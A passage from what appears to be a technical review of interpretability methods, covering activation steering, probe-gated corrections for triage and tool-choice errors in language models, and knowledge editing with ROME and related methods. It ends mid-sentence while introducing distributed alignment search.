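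*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) deals with compensation by holding some downstream components at the values they had before the cut. When no components were held, removing the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for removing their backups, which makes the backups look like the main mechanism. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold, the effects were 1.16 for the name-copying heads and 0.60 for the backups. The held values come from the model's own run on the same prompt, so the procedure needs no correct answers. To account for side effects, the paper's "net" score subtracts the average damage to the model's other tasks from the damage to the target task.

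## Editing every input or only suspected errors: clinical triage and tool choice

SHIFT removed gender features from every biography and made some correct answers wrong. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off in medical triage. They gave language models 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged 144 of the messages hazardous and 256 benign.

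They tested two models. Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts, whose strengths a user can set. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is an ordinary chat model with 28 layers. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards and Qwen detected 65.

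### What the probe found

A probe on Qwen's internal state distinguished hazardous from benign messages far better than Qwen's replies did. At layer 23, its AUROC (or AUC) was 0.982, so it would rank a random hazardous message above a random benign one 98.2 per cent of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate of 45.1 per cent from this figure and call the 53-point difference a knowledge-action gap.

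The true gap is probably smaller. AUROC and detection rate measure different things, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The scoring program was also too strict, because it did not count advice addressed to the care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version raises Qwen's detection rate to 72.9 per cent.

The dataset is another reason for caution, because most of the hazards and most of the benign messages came from different sources. A physician invented 200 of the messages for the study, and these included 132 of the 144 hazards. The other 200 came from real patient encounters and included 188 of the 256 benign messages. A classifier that recognised only a message's source would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe clearly did better, but it scored 0.96 even at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so some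 of what it picked up may have been wording and style.

### Four ways to push the model

Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on what the probe could read. All the edits were unconditional.

- Concept steering set 20 of Steerling's concepts, chosen for their association with the type of hazard, to a fixed level.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder at Qwen's layer 14. Of the 3,695 features associated with hazards, it held the top 20 at their average level on detected hazards.
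- Activation patching, as the study uses the term, added a fixed direction at layer 22. To choose the layer, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's state into next-token scores as if it were the last layer.
- The "truthfulness separator vector" was another fixed direction, added at layer 23, where the probe had worked best.

The two fixed directions have the same formula. If h̄_detected and h̄_missed are the average states on hazards that Qwen detected and missed, the edit is

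v = (h̄_detected − h̄_missed) / ‖h̄_detected − h̄_missed‖,  h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The table gives the main results. The Steerling rows cover only the invented messages.

| Edit | Misses corrected | Detections spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
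| Qwen, hazard features held | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

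The Steerling edit that appeared to work best switched off the hazard concepts, which would not be expected to help the model detect hazards. Editing random concepts did no worse, so both edits probably just disturbed the model. In that model, 99.92 per cent of concept activations were below 0.01, which suggests that the concept layer contributes little to the output.

Feature steering changed nothing, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, as they do in the self-repair experiments. That could be right, but they didn't test it, and a software fault that kept the edit from reaching the model would also have produced no change.

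At strength 1, the truthfulness vector did no better than a random direction. Some of these flips may not come from steering. Qwen's original replies used random sampling, while its steered replies always used the most likely token, and that difference alone could flip a few cases in each direction.

At higher strengths, the direction seems to matter. At strength 5, the truthfulness vector had a net gain of 10, compared with a net loss of 6 for the random direction. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10, the best setting. Even this setting left 60 of the 79 misses (76 per cent) uncorrected.

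Part of the +15 may be specific to the cases tested, because Basu and colleagues scored the vector on the same 65 detections and 79 misses they had derived it from. This is an answer leak, and the risk of overfitting is greater because the vector has 3,584 numbers and came from only 144 cases. They also don't report how steering affected the benign messages. Qwen had correctly passed 216 of these, and if steering raised false alarms on more than 15 (about 7 per cent), it would have made the model less accurate overall.

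### Why a readable state may not be steerable

A probe can detect hazards perfectly and still be useless for steering. Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, a and b. The number a is +1 for every hazard and −1 for every benign message, but the rest of the model uses only b, which is sometimes wrong. Although a probe that reads a makes no mistakes, raising a does not change the model's output.

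If the model's decision depends on r·h, where r is the direction that later layers respond to, adding αv to h changes the decision score by α(r·v). When v is perpendicular to r, the score stays the same however large α is. Training a probe finds a direction that separates the classes, but doesn't require that direction to align with r.

The triage experiment had further mismatches. The probe used the average state over all the tokens in the message, while the edit changed only the last token's state. The vector separated detected hazards from missed ones, rather than hazardous messages from benign ones, and the directions for these two contrasts were about 60 degrees apart.

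Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a steerable direction much more thoroughly. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle where the model combines up to six numbers to reach a target and can back out of dead ends. By the end of the model's working, probes could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether its final answer would be right.

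They then steered with three kinds of vector at many layers, positions and strengths. In one comparison on 256 test problems, differences between average states corrected at most 5 answers while making 4 correct answers wrong. Probe directions applied to all 22 attention heads corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. A vector trained to make correct final answers more likely corrected 5 and made 3 wrong at best.

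So a vector trained on correct answers can still fail, probably because each puzzle has a different solution and no single vector can steer the model toward all of them. In triage, the same response ("this is urgent") is right for every hazard, so a fixed vector has a much better chance of working.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Steering worked much better in Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*. The same Qwen model acted as an agent on live websites. At each step the prompt listed the available actions, and the agent had to choose one and copy the page element's identifier. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 actions it named something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the page didn't have.

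A probe could predict these errors with an AUC of 0.80 before the agent wrote any tokens. Aghzal and colleagues turned the probe's weights into a steering vector pointing towards valid actions. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the point where the agent starts writing the identifier.

| Strength | Invented elements fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
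| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 41 invented elements and 129 valid actions. If those are the sample sizes, the best row corresponds to 35 invented elements fixed and 9 valid actions broken. Layer 18 gave almost the same result at strength 40, so the result is unlikely to come from one lucky setting. At higher strengths, the push ruins the output.

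Part of the difference from triage comes from how success is defined. An action counts as fixed if its element is on the list, even if clicking it does nothing for the task. The prompt contains every acceptable answer, so the edit only has to make the agent copy one. Scoring also depends on a short identifier, whereas the triage program searched for phrases in a reply of up to 300 tokens.

Timing also mattered, as the same method applied at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5 per cent and broke 10.8 per cent. Neither study varied the other factors one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

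The 85.4 per cent doesn't show where the fault is either. Aghzal and colleagues tried several dozen ways of amplifying attention heads and damping MLPs, and the best fixed only 8.9 per cent. The steering vector also depended partly on the prompt's layout. When they replaced the original list format with a numbered list, the same vector fixed 58.1 per cent and still broke 7.0 per cent.

### Detecting the error before correcting it

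A probe that predicts errors could also be used to decide when to steer. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) built gated edits of this kind for models that use tools, and counted what the changed answers became.

Li and Li's main test was When2Call, a benchmark where the model has four options: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or decline because no available tool can help. Answering directly is never correct in this dataset. The model's choice is whichever of four candidate responses it gives the highest probability. They define an error type by the correct action and the action the model chose instead, such as calling a tool when it should have declined.

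Their procedure for each error type has four steps:

1. Collect the training examples where the model made this error.
2. Train a probe, which they call a router, to tell these errors from all the training examples that the model got right.
3. Find a direction that favours the right action over the wrong one.
4. Run the model on a new input. If the router's confidence passes a threshold, run the model again with the correction added.

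The second run is necessary because the router reads a later layer than the one the edit changes. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the router reads layer 26 and the edit changes layer 21.

In their three most recent evaluations, on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, Li and Li computed the direction from gradients. For each training error, G_right and G_wrong describe how small changes to the MLP's output would change the scores of the right and the wrong action. The direction is

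d = unit(average of unit(G_right − G_wrong))

where "unit" rescales a vector to length 1. The edit is then

h′ = h + q·s·d

Here h is the MLP's output, s is its typical length on training inputs that trigger the router, and q is the dose. Splitting the strength into s and q makes doses comparable between models, because a dose of 1 gives a correction as long as a typical output.

The product q·s is the perturbation budget. For matched controls, Li and Li gave other directions the same budget and sent them through the same router.

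The controls were necessary. On Phi-3.5-mini the correction had a net gain of 55, but a random direction gained 14, and so did the correction with its sign reversed. The model initially answered only 264 of 548 test items correctly, so even an arbitrary edit had more wrong answers than right ones to change. On Mistral-7B the correction gained 12 and random directions gained 29 on average, so there is no reason to think the chosen direction was special. The correction failed a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B.

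The other five models passed. In the three most recent evaluations, Li and Li fixed all the settings before opening the test data and compared the correction with 59 random directions. None of the random directions matched it on any of the three models.

They also found that a layer where errors are easy to detect may be a poor layer for correcting them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was about 0.96 at every layer from 16 to 22, but the net gain on validation data was 13 at layer 16 and 46 at layer 20.

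### Leaving the wrong action

Because the model has four options rather than two, changing a wrong decision does not always correct it. Li and Li therefore sort the outcomes into five groups. A wrong decision can stay the same, become right, or change to a different wrong action, and a right decision that the edit touches can stay right or become wrong.

They illustrate this with an edit that switches a model from calling a flight-search tool to asking the user for more information. If the user never gave a departure city, the switch is correct. If the user wanted something the tool can't do, the model should have declined, so the edit has replaced one error with another. If the request was already complete, the edit has replaced a correct response with a wrong one.

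| Model | Errors that left the wrong action | Reached the right action | Reached another wrong action | Right decisions touched | Of these, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 153 | 107 (70%) | 46 | 93 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 38 (73%) | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 37 (58%) | 27 | 50 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 17 (63%) | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The net gain leaves out the fourth column because replacing one wrong action with another doesn't change accuracy, so edits that behave quite differently can have the same net gain. Li and Li compared the correction inside Qwen3-8B with a fixed adjustment that changes the scores of the candidate actions but not the model's internals. The internal edit had a net gain of 40, and the score adjustment had one of 39.

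| | Internal edit | Score adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| All errors fixed | 40 | 41 |
| Right answers broken | 0 | 2 |
| Target errors that reached the right action | 38 | 37 |
| Target errors that reached another wrong action | 14 | 21 |

The internal edit changed seven fewer errors into another wrong action than the score adjustment did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.189). The two methods corrected about the same number of errors (p = 1.0). Li and Li had not planned the comparison in advance and claim no advantage for either method. On Qwen3-4B, the score adjustment corrected more errors (44 against 37) but also made more right decisions wrong (6 against 1).

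An adjustment at the very end of the model repairs about as many mistakes as an edit at layer 21, so the success of the layer 21 edit is weak evidence that anything was wrong at that layer. This near-tie matters more for a causal diagnosis than the seven errors. Li and Li don't claim to have found the faulty component.

The count also weights all wrong actions equally. An unnecessary question to the user usually does less harm than a tool call with an invented departure city, so some changes from one wrong action to another may be improvements.

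### With and without the gate

Li and Li also ran the edits without the router. In the three newest evaluations, the edits still applied only where the model had chosen the suspect action, calling a tool, so they weren't fully unconditional. The next table compares the results. MetaTool is a simpler benchmark with only two options, using a tool or not, and its row gives separate figures for unneeded and missed tool calls. The last two columns come from Li and Li's reported counts and ratios.

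| Model | Net with gate | Net without gate | Corrections lost through the gate | Broken answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +62 | −32 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B on MetaTool | +8.6 and +13.0 | −39 and −34 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | +38 | +13 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B | +36 | +31 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +16 | +17 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on When2Call | +79 | +94 | 24 | 9 |

The Phi-3.5-mini figures come from a repeat run, which is why the gated gain is 62 and not 55.

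Whether a gate raises the net gain depends on what it lets through. Suppose the ungated edit would touch E errors and C right answers, correcting each error with probability a and breaking each right answer with probability b. The gate opens for a share t of the errors and a share f of the right answers. If a and b stay the same for the inputs it selects, the net gains are

without the gate: aE − bC

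with the gate: atE − bfC

The gate therefore raises the net gain when the damage it prevents, b(1 − f)C, is larger than the corrections it prevents, a(1 − t)E.

On MetaTool the model was right 77.3 per cent of the time before any edit, so C was large compared with E. The two corrections also have opposite effects, one discouraging tool use and the other encouraging it, so without a gate each can cause the kind of error the other is meant to fix.

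The outcome was the opposite for Qwen2.5-7B on When2Call. The ungated edit fixed 116 answers and broke 22, while the gated edit fixed 92 and broke 13. The gate prevented 9 broken answers but also 24 corrections, so it lowered the net gain by 15.

The net gain doesn't settle which version is better, because it weights breaking a right answer and leaving a wrong one equally. In this case the gate is worth using if breaking a right answer is more than about 2.7 times as bad as leaving a wrong one. Users who have come to rely on the model's right answers might well think it is.

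### False alarms and misses

When a gate misses an error, the answer stays wrong. In Qwen3-8B, the router missed 15 of the 87 target errors. After the edit, 49 were still wrong, so in most of those the router fired but the push did not produce the right action.

When the router flags a decision that was already right, the edit can make it wrong. On Phi-3.5-mini, the router fired on 200 errors and 93 right decisions, and the edit broke 52 of those 93. That is 19.7 per cent of all the model's right decisions, but 55.9 per cent of the ones it edited. The higher figure measures how risky the edit is when the router fires by mistake, while a selective router keeps the lower one down by leaving most inputs unedited.

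Raising the router's threshold to 0.9 meant that fewer correct decisions were edited, but the edit still broke more than half of those. The router had learned to recognise likely errors, and its confidence wasn't useful for predicting which correct decisions would survive the edit.

The number of broken answers also varied much more between runs than the net gain did. Over five versions of the Phi-3.5-mini experiment, it ranged from 16 to 52, while the net gain stayed between 53 and 67.

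The edits broke no correct decisions in Qwen3-8B, but its router touched only six of them. With so few cases, the true rate of damage could be as high as 39.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, researchers would need the router to touch at least 59 correct decisions without breaking any, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. None of the models Li and Li tested met that standard.

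Qwen3-8B was still the only model to pass the full set of ten conditions, which measured damage against all right decisions. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B failed because it was uncertain which actions their changed answers moved to. For Qwen3-4B, the 95 per cent interval for the share of changed errors that moved to the right action was 46 to 70 per cent, so it was unclear whether even half of them did.

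### What a gate gives away

To train the router, Li and Li needed to know which answers were wrong and what the right action was. They used labels only from the training and validation data and froze the router before the test, so it had no access to the test answers. Its output could still convey what it had learned from the labels. For example, whenever a router for "called a tool but should have declined" fires, it predicts that the right answer is to decline.

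On Qwen3-8B, the router fired on 72 of the target errors and on 6 right decisions. A program that declined whenever the router fired, whatever the model answered, would correct all 72 errors and break at most 6 right decisions, for a net gain of at least 66. The internal edit gained 38 on the same errors. On Qwen3-4B, the program would gain at least 68, compared with 36 for the edit.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the edits, because Li and Li chose the smallest dose that met their criteria. Even so, the router alone had enough information to outperform the edits. Basu and colleagues suggest a similar use for their triage probe, which could flag doubtful cases for a person to review without steering the model.

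The edit's direction also contributed to the corrections. With the same gate on Qwen3-8B, the chosen direction corrected 38 errors, while the best of the 59 random directions corrected only 8. But the chosen direction also came from labelled errors, since its formula requires the right action for each training example. The gate was trained to detect when declining was the right answer, and the direction made the model decline, so together they could correct a mistake that arose elsewhere in the model.

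The leak is worse if researchers build the gate from failures on the test items, because the gate can then memorise which answers to change. Holding out the test items prevents this, but the gate can still learn the task from the training labels. A gate would not need a list of past mistakes if it opened when the model's answer conflicted with a state decoded from the model's activations.

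## Fact edits that succeed at layers the diagnosis did not pick

In Li and Li's tool-choice experiments, a layer where errors were easy to detect could be a poor place to correct them. Researchers had found a similar mismatch in knowledge editing three years earlier. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that the model states a different fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The best-known method begins by diagnosing where the model stores the fact, and its inventors took the edit's success as confirmation of the diagnosis.

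### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every internal state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that the model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
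3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the state at one token and one layer to its saved value. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
4. Do the same for every other token and layer.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as they process its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

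To test this, they devised Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one matrix W in one middle-layer MLP. They treated W as a lookup table. Its input k, the key, identifies the subject, and its output Wk, the value, holds what the model knows about it. With the layer chosen, ROME has three steps:

1. Compute the subject's key k\* by averaging the MLP's internal activation at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
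2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the desired object o\*. The search minimises −log P(o\* | prompt, MLP output = v), averaged over several contexts, plus a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
3. Write the new pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the MLP now outputs the chosen value when it meets the subject. For any other key k, the edit adds only a fraction of the change v\* − Wk\*, namely

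(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The new matrix is in place on every input, but this fraction acts as a soft gate that responds to the subject. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this property to identify the edited layer.

Step 2 introduces the desired answer by training the vector v on it, as learned activation edits do. The search adjusts v until the model, with all its later layers running as usual, outputs "Paris". Step 3 only makes the MLP output that v. The procedure does not require W to have stored "Seattle" originally.

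Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. As in the toy model's label swap, every target is wrong and ROME installs it anyway. After editing, the false object was more likely than the true one in 100 per cent of 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, and in 96.4 per cent when the prompts were paraphrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true object was more likely in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before any edit.

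"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested edits at a range of layers and tokens. Averaged over facts, edits carried over best to new wordings when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where the tracing effects had also peaked. The authors took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

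In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues compared, for each fact separately, the layers it traced to with the layers where editing it worked best. Averages over many facts can agree even if an individual fact's trace is no guide to where to edit it. For example, most facts might trace to the middle layers while most edits work best there for an unrelated reason. The study used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already knew. Many of these facts traced to layers outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9, including layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

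They applied ROME to each fact at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. If p is the probability of the false answer, their rewrite score is

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

so a score of 1 means the edit achieved the largest possible increase. The average was 0.99 at layer 6 and above 0.96 at every other layer except the last.

At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

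Those two figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME almost always worked except at the last layer, so most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Two further checks are more convincing. On paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance in scores, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added just 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues also selected 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, so that each edit was clearly inside or outside the diagnosed layers. For these facts, tracing explained only an extra 0.2 points of the variance in rewrite scores.

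Another possible explanation is that tracing is meant to locate the old, true fact, while the edit writes a new, false one. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks to narrow this difference. They used ROME, fine-tuning at one layer, fine-tuning at five adjacent layers, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can install many facts at once and spreads its changes over several layers. For each task, the table gives an example about the Autonomous University of Madrid and the largest increase in explained variance from tracing under any of the four methods.

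| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Say "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Say "Spain" even though the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

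Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and has the same goal. Even there, it helped noticeably only with fine-tuning, adding 2.7 points at one layer and 3.2 at five, compared with 0.3 for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. Always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than following the trace of each fact.

### What success at another layer shows

We can use the rewrite scores to estimate roughly how strongly a successful edit supports the diagnosed location. If we treat them as success rates, ROME works at least 96 per cent of the time at almost any layer. Even if it never failed at the diagnosed layer, by Bayes' rule a success would multiply the odds that the diagnosis is right by at most 1/0.96, or about 1.04. A researcher who gave the diagnosis a 50 per cent chance before the edit should give it about 51 per cent afterwards.

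An edit can succeed at a layer the trace did not pick even when the trace is correct, because a large enough contribution to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh what several others add. Suppose the trace correctly finds that layers 10 and 15 each add 2 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" will still change the answer, whether it acts at layer 6 or layer 20. Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which one edited layer overrides information that the model has gathered over five or ten others.

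Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed at many middle layers, and success at one of them can support a claim about the middle layers as a group but not about that particular layer. The successful edits at layers 1 and 25 are harder to explain this way, because those layers are well outside the middle. It isn't clear how interchangeable layers are in general. Both papers cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on reordering layers, but one cites it as showing that reordering does little harm and the other as showing that it does a lot.

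Hase and colleagues defend tracing by distinguishing where a model carries a fact during an ordinary run, which tracing is meant to find, from where a change of weights will best alter what the model says. On this view, a successful edit at another layer doesn't show that tracing put the fact in the wrong place. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

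I think that defence is right about tracing, but it removes the support that ROME was meant to provide.

If the two questions differ, a successful edit can't confirm a causal trace, although Meng and colleagues had used it that way. Some later users of ROME skip the diagnosis. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at an editing library's default layer without causal tracing.

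### The old fact survives

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They used 3,000 edited facts to train a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros that switches off some entries of the edited matrix. The training objective was to make the original answer more likely than the new one while removing few weights and preserving other predictions. They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on.

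| Model | ROME: weights removed | ROME: edits reversed | MEMIT: weights removed | MEMIT: edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 4.5% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 7.9% | 70% |

The percentages of weights refer to one edited layer. "Reversed" means that the old answer was again more likely than the new one. By a stricter measure, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60 to 78 per cent of cases.

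A mask can only remove weights, so it could hardly have supplied hundreds of separate facts. Most of the old answers must still have been in the model. Some information may have leaked, though, because the training used original answers and the test facts involved the same ten relations. The 1,700 test facts for ROME had only 204 different original answers, so the mask may have learned to favour common ones. Testing it on new relations would help to rule this out.

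Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' effect to what they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributes about 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it normally would to the original one's. Later attention layers then add far more than usual to the new answer, while later MLPs behave much as before. On this account, the edited signal dominates what attention passes on, and the old fact never reaches the output. The mask reversed the edits and also removed the extra contribution from attention.

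That result doesn't isolate attention as the cause. The mask acts on the edited MLP, and weakening the signal there would reduce both the later attention and the success of the edit, even if the signal mainly reached the output by another route. A path-specific test would leave the MLP's output unchanged and block only what attention does with it. Holmov and colleagues also call the mechanism necessary, because keeping the mask in place during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 per cent, but it can't be necessary for the edits that still worked.

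Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, reached a compatible picture by a different method. They measured how much the output c of each attention layer or MLP changes the log-probability of a word y when it joins the residual stream h:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They then subtracted the same quantity for the unedited model. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, attention in the middle and later layers provided most of the increase for the new answer, and attention and MLPs together pushed the old answer down. The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that states the new fact in the prompt. Since the prompt method changes no weights, late attention may be where a new answer shows up regardless of how it was introduced. The scores are also observational. They describe where an edit takes effect, which may not be where the model stored the old fact.

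Cao and colleagues then built a steering method, MEGA, that acts in those layers when a detector classifies the prompt as being about the edited fact. Its results show how the strength of an edit affects what we can learn from it about the fact's location. The table gives GPT-2 XL's average score over five measures of editing quality, for the full method and a weaker version that changes only the attention outputs.

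| Layers steered | Full method | Attention outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.277 | 0.239 |
| 0–25 | 0.598 | 0.541 |
| 15–40 | 0.958 | 0.898 |
| 20–36 | 0.952 | 0.839 |
| 22–47 | 0.956 | 0.862 |
| 31–47 | 0.958 | 0.593 |

The full method works equally well in every range that starts at layer 15 or later, so its success is weak evidence of which range matters. The weaker version does much worse when confined to layers 31 to 47, which is better evidence that the layers before 31 contribute something.

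### When context brings the old answer back

An edited model can also revert to its old answer without any further change to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when certain text is placed before the prompt. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president names Joe Biden again if the prompt begins "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They also tried opening with an encyclopedia summary of the old answer and with the old answer repeated several times.

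On LLaMA3-8B, ROME succeeded on every plain prompt. The model returned to the old answer in 38 per cent of cases when the prompt opened with the question, 55 per cent with the summary and 62 per cent with the repetition. Xie and colleagues had kept only cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method had already reverted, so these rates don't apply to edits in general. Every opening also names the old answer, and naming an answer in the prompt might make even an unedited model more likely to give it. A good control would use the same openings to suggest wrong answers about facts that the model learned in training.

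Xie and colleagues traced the reversion to certain attention heads in the later layers, whose outputs favour the old answer. Switching these heads off after a ROME edit lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and raised that of the new answer from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent, so the old answer was still more probable on average. Some fall in the old answer's probability was likely, because they had chosen the heads for favouring it.

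Late attention promotes the new answer in one set of experiments and the old answer in another. These findings are compatible because an opening that names Joe Biden gives attention other information to move.

### Whether a fact edit is a repair

ROME reliably changes the answer to a single question. Calling the edit a repair of a stored fact is a stronger claim, because other answers that depend on the fact should then change too. Cao and colleagues tested whether they do with 120 edits, such as giving the musician Prince a different sibling.

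| Test after a ROME edit | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 96% | 99% |
| A fact about the new answer (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 22% | 20% |
| The edited fact, reached indirectly (the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records) | 0% | 4% |

Models often struggle with two-step questions even without an edit, so the edit may not have caused all of these failures. But the results are what one would expect if ROME overrides an answer without changing what produced it, as the gold-label push does in the toy model. Circuit-restricted weight edits try to address these failures.

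An edit can be very hard to undo by challenging the model and still not spread to related facts. On CounterFact, when a prompt expressed doubt about the new answer and asked the model to reconsider, GPT-2 XL kept ROME's edits in 36 per cent of cases and LLaMA2-7B kept them in 3 per cent. Both models kept MEGA's edits in every case. Yet with MEGA's edits, LLaMA2-7B correctly answered only 7 per cent of the questions about the new answer, fewer than with ROME's.

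The edits can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Holmov and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. After a ROME edit, perplexity rose from 17.8 to an average of 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in LLaMA-3.2. MEMIT raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity only to 17.9, but the mask reversed most of MEMIT's edits too, so an edit that does little damage may still be only an override.

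How much this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. An override may be enough to update the name of a president if users ask directly, but not to delete private or dangerous information, which would remain in the model for others to recover. If someone has maliciously edited a model, the survival of the old fact is an advantage, and Holmov and colleagues suggest using their mask to restore the original answers.

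## Learned subspace edits trained on the desired answer

ROME trains a separate vector for each fact it changes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains one edit for a family of prompts, and researchers use it to test claims about how a model reaches its answers. Like ROME, DAS trains on the answer the experimenter wants, so its edit can produce that answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

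### Searching for a direction

DAS is a form of activation patching, which some researchers call an interchange intervention. DAS copies only the part of an activation that lies along a learned direction, because models often spread one piece of information over many neurons. If h is the recipient's state, h_donor the donor's and d a direction of length 1, the patched state is

h′ = h + (d·h_donor − d·h)d

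d·h measures how far the state extends along d. The edit replaces this value with the donor's value and leaves the part of the state perpendicular to d unchanged.

The researcher starts from a hypothesised algorithm. In the name task, GPT-2 small might detect whether the repeated name came first or second and then output the other name. Suppose the recipient prompt mentions "Mary and John", the donor prompt mentions "John and Mary", and both end with "John gave a book to". The repeated name comes second in the recipient and first in the donor. If d carries this position, replacing its value in the recipient with the donor's should make the model avoid the first name, "Mary", and answer "John".

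DAS searches for d by gradient descent, typically minimising

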